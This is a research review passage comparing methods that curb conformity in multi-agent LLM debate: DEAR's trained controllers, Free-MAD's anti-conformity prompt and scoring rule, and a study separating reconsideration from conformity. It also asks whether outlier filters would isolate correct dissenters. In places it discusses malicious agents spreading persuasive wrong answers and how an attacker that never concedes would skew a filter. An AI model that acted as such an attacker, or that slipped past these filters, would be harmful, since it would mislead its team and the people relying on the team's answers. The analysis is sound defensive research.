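where $b_{ij}$ stands for agent $i$'s tendency to consult peer $j$ and $u_i$ for its uncertainty. Suppose two of three agents have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.70 to the third. The two that agree each get an uncertainty of 0.65, and the third gets 0.68. These values are the same whether the third agent is right or wrong.

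BlindGuard also measures similarity, but it always cuts off the agents that score as most unusual. DEAR's controllers learn by trial and error how to respond to similarity. They are rewarded only at the end of a debate, and only if the group's final answer matches the known one, so neither agreement nor independence earns a reward for its own sake. The mathematics controllers trained on GSM8K questions, and those for other subjects on ARC-Challenge.

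A published example shows how the controllers can help a correct dissenter. Three agents had to use an expression with the factor $1/(4\pi)^6$ to work out how many loops a physics diagram contained. One agent correctly answered three, and the other two answered six. The first controller stopped the lone agent from reading its peers' messages but let both peers read its message. The second set the lone agent's randomness to 0.10 and the others' to 0.75 and 0.70. One peer then worked out that each loop contributes $1/(4\pi)^2$ and changed its answer to three, and the other switched a round later. An outlier filter that isolated the lone agent would have hidden its message from its peers while still letting it read theirs.

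### Holding out and winning the vote

Wu and colleagues report two measures for agents in the minority. Harmful conformity is the share of right minority answers that change to a wrong majority's answer in the next round. Beneficial correction is the share of wrong minority answers that change to a right majority's answer. The table gives the results for teams of three Qwen3-8B agents. CortexDebate is an earlier method that uses the models' confidence to decide who reads whom.

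| Benchmark | Method | Accuracy | Harmful conformity | Beneficial correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Ordinary debate | 93.5% | 43.3% | 65.2% |
| | CortexDebate | 94.0% | 19.2% | 69.7% |
| | DEAR | 94.0% | 12.5% | 84.2% |
| MATH-500 | Ordinary debate | 76.3% | 51.4% | 73.9% |
| | CortexDebate | 69.3% | 23.3% | 59.6% |
| | DEAR | 85.0% | 18.3% | 82.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | Ordinary debate | 90.0% | 22.5% | 74.5% |
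| | CortexDebate | 91.8% | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| | DEAR | 93.3% | 14.2% | 94.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Ordinary debate | 68.8% | 41.7% | 79.3% |
| | CortexDebate | 70.8% | 20.8% | 68.3% |
| | DEAR | 80.8% | 18.3% | 86.7% |

On TruthfulQA, harmful conformity fell by more than half and accuracy rose by 12 percentage points. On GSM8K, harmful conformity fell even more sharply, but accuracy rose by only half a percentage point, which is two of the 400 test questions.

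One reason is that there was little to correct on GSM8K. A majority vote on independent answers already got 93.0% right, so the majority failed on only about 28 questions, and on some of those no agent had the right answer. The conformity rates on GSM8K must therefore be based on few cases, although the paper doesn't give the counts.

The other reason is that a correct dissenter that holds out still loses the vote by two to one unless it persuades at least one of the others. Neither measure counts majority members who change their answers. On MATH-500, CortexDebate cut harmful conformity by 28 points compared with ordinary debate, but accuracy fell by 7 points and wrong minorities corrected themselves less often.

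Part of DEAR's gain on TruthfulQA came from avoiding the drop in accuracy that ordinary debate caused. A majority vote without debate scored 74.0%, which was 5.2 points above ordinary debate and 6.8 points below DEAR.

DEAR also helped a larger model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which scored 83% on 100 TruthfulQA questions, compared with 74% in ordinary debate. The controllers also worked on subjects they were not trained on, though less well. With GPT-4o-mini agents, controllers trained on mathematics raised TruthfulQA accuracy from 72.0% to 76.0%, while controllers trained on ARC-Challenge raised it to 83.5%.

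The instructions to the agents may account for some of the improvement. DEAR tells agents to work through the key steps again before reading their peers' messages, and to consider an objection only if it identifies a specific wrong step. The other methods used the same role descriptions, but the paper does not say whether they also had these instructions. None of the tests included a hostile agent, which could write messages that resemble the majority's.

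### Telling agents to resist

In *FREE-MAD*, Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025) used a prompt instead of trained controllers. They warned each agent that malicious peers might be spreading wrong answers, and told it to list its own steps, name the exact errors in its peers' reasoning, check whether it had made similar errors, and decide whether to change its answer. The agent may not use majority opinion as a reason, and it must keep its own answer if it can't tell whether the others are right.

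Free-MAD also replaces the final vote with a score for each answer, based on what every agent answered in each round. Each agent's first answer gets 20 points. In the next round, an agent that keeps its answer adds 10 points to it, while an agent that switches removes 12.5 points from the old answer and adds 15 to the new one. Later rounds count for less. The reasoning is that agents told to resist the majority will switch only when they find a real mistake, so a switch is evidence for the new answer.

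This rule does less for a correct dissenter than it may seem to. Suppose $n_A$ agents start with answer A and a smaller number, $n_B$, start with B, and $m$ agents then switch from A to B. After one exchange, the scores are

$$S_A = 30\,n_A - 22.5\,m, \qquad S_B = 30\,n_B + 15\,m,$$

so B wins only if $m$ is greater than $0.8\,(n_A - n_B)$. In an ordinary vote, B wins if $m$ is greater than $0.5\,(n_A - n_B)$. If one agent of five starts with the right answer and persuades two others, it wins the vote by three to two but loses on score, 60 to 75. The first answers count so heavily that the rule favors the original majority.

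Cui and colleagues used teams of three or four agents, in which this difference rarely matters. If two answers have support at the start and all switches go one way, the score and the vote disagree only when the vote is tied. The scoring rule nevertheless raised average accuracy far more than the instruction did:

| Debate prompt | Final decision | One exchange, eight benchmarks | Two exchanges, six benchmarks |
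|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Majority vote | 54.1% | 62.7% |
| Anti-conformity | Majority vote | 55.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary | Score | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Anti-conformity | Score | 64.4% | 70.4% |

Much of the scoring rule's benefit probably comes from resolving ties, including cases where every agent ends with a different answer. Cui and colleagues point out that a vote must break a tie at random or take the first answer. When a vote made the decision, the anti-conformity instruction had almost no effect after two exchanges. It raised accuracy from 62.5% to 70.0% on one set of arithmetic problems, but accuracy fell from 58.8% to 53.8% on MATH-500. Most benchmarks had only 80 questions, so each of these changes reflects only a few answers.

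The researchers found that weaker models became too rigid under the instruction to switch to correct reasoning. Requiring an agent to look for errors can also make it invent them. In one published response, an agent had to decode a phrase in a simple letter-shift cipher. A peer had correctly decoded it as "ENCRYPTED WORD", but the agent insisted that both words decoded to "ENCRYPTED". It still chose the right multiple-choice option.

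The claim that Free-MAD withstands attacks is based on a narrow test. In a "communication attack", half of the agents stopped receiving their peers' messages. Ordinary debate lost up to 20% of its accuracy, whereas Free-MAD kept its accuracy and occasionally did slightly better. The test shows that Free-MAD can cope with lost messages, which is useful in an unreliable network. But because none of the agents lied, it doesn't show whether the warning about malicious peers helps against a persuasive false argument.

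### Where changed answers come from

DEAR's measure of beneficial correction counts any switch to the majority's answer when the majority is right, even if the agent found its own mistake while rechecking. Wu and colleagues tested a version in which agents read nothing from their peers, and it was less accurate than the full system, so private rechecking does not explain the whole gain. They did not report the two conformity measures for that version.

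Hao and colleagues separated these causes in an experiment with five GPT-4o agents. Each agent answered a disputed question again under three conditions, starting from the same first answer each time: seeing nothing from its peers, seeing only their answers, and seeing their answers and reasoning. If the agent changed its answer without seeing anything from its peers, the researchers attributed the change to reconsideration. If it kept its answer in that condition but adopted a peer's answer when it saw only the answers, they called the change conformity. If it switched to a peer's answer only after reading the reasoning, they counted the change separately.

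| Source of the change | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Reading peers' reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Another 1,687 of the 5,200 answers did not change in any condition, and 143 fit none of these categories. The boundaries between categories are not exact, because an agent that kept its answer in one private trial might have changed it in another.

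Conformity thus corrected slightly more answers than it spoiled, while changes that required peers' reasoning spoiled slightly more than they corrected. Of the agents that were wrong at first and did not correct themselves alone, 49% had no peer with the right answer. When a peer did have the right answer, agents were more likely to adopt it than agents with a right answer were to give it up, by 8.8 percentage points after adjusting for how many peers shared the agent's first answer.

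Hao and colleagues then tried to reduce conformity with a prompt that told agents not to change their answer merely because others disagreed, and to switch only if they could identify a concrete reason why their first answer was wrong and the alternative better. Among agents that had been right at first and had stayed right when reconsidering alone, they gave the prompt to the 294 that a statistical model rated most likely to give in. Harmful conformity fell from 52.7% to 39.1%, and accuracy rose from 42.5% to 57.1%.

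A real team couldn't select agents this way because it wouldn't know which ones were right. The selection also made the prompt safe, since every selected agent started with the right answer and could only become wrong by changing it.

The researchers therefore tested a version that used only information available during a debate, such as how many peers shared an agent's answer. They gave the prompt to the 20% of all agents most likely to adopt a peer's answer (1,040 cases). Their reported percentages correspond to 15 fewer harmful changes, 22 fewer corrections and 57 fewer changes from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy changed by −0.8 points (interval −3.5 to 2.0), so there was no detectable benefit.

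The study's model predicted fairly well which agents would follow a peer (AUC 0.80), but was much worse at predicting which would be misled (AUC 0.66). Agents were right at first in only 37% of the disputed cases, so a general instruction to stand firm mostly preserved wrong answers.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) scores methods against both right and wrong peers. If existing methods do lie on one frontier, as the title claims, making a model harder to mislead also makes it harder to correct. DEAR appears to avoid this trade-off, since it reduced harmful conformity and increased beneficial correction on all four benchmarks. But beneficial correction includes agents that corrected themselves, so DEAR may have improved how agents recheck their own answers more than how they judge peers. In either case, resistance improves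 accuracy only if it depends on the quality of the peers' reasons, because a resistant agent that can't tell good objections from bad ones will reject both.

### Would a filter flag agents that hold out?

None of these experiments combined its method with an outlier filter, but the two could work against each other. A correct dissenter that gives in after the first round stops looking unusual, while one that holds out remains an outlier and goes through the filter again in every round. If, for illustration, a filter had a 20% chance of isolating a dissenter each round, the chance of being isolated at least once in three rounds would be 49%. DEAR could increase the risk further by shielding the dissenter from its peers and lowering its randomness, which would probably make its messages more repetitive.

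The earlier idea of lowering trust in stubborn agents would also penalize correct dissenters, who may hold out more often than wrong ones. In the TruthfulQA experiment with ordinary debate, 58.3% of correct minority answers and 20.7% of wrong ones did not change to the majority's answer in the next round. With DEAR, the figures were 81.7% and 13.3%.

Suppose a lone dissenter starts with a 25% chance of being right, about the average in the Minority Sentinel panel. If it has not joined the majority after one round, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities that its first answer was right:

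$$\text{ordinary debate: } \frac{0.25 \times 0.583}{0.25 \times 0.583 + 0.75 \times 0.207} = 0.48,$$

$$\text{DEAR: } \frac{0.25 \times 0.817}{0.25 \times 0.817 + 0.75 \times 0.133} = 0.67.$$

So with DEAR, a filter that isolated persistent dissenters would usually remove agents that had been right. The calculation is approximate because some agents that didn't join the majority may have switched to a third answer. If a prompt made both right and wrong dissenters hold out 90% of the time, the probability that a persistent dissenter had been right would stay at 25%.

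An attacker also changes the calculation, because it has no reason to give in. If every wrong dissenter were an attacker that never gave in, a persistent dissenter in a DEAR team would have only a 21% chance of being right, slightly lower than before it held out. Testing agents on questions with known answers would not reveal how many dissenters in a live debate are attackers. Auditing the evidence behind the answer could still help, because the audit doesn't depend on how long an agent has defended its position.
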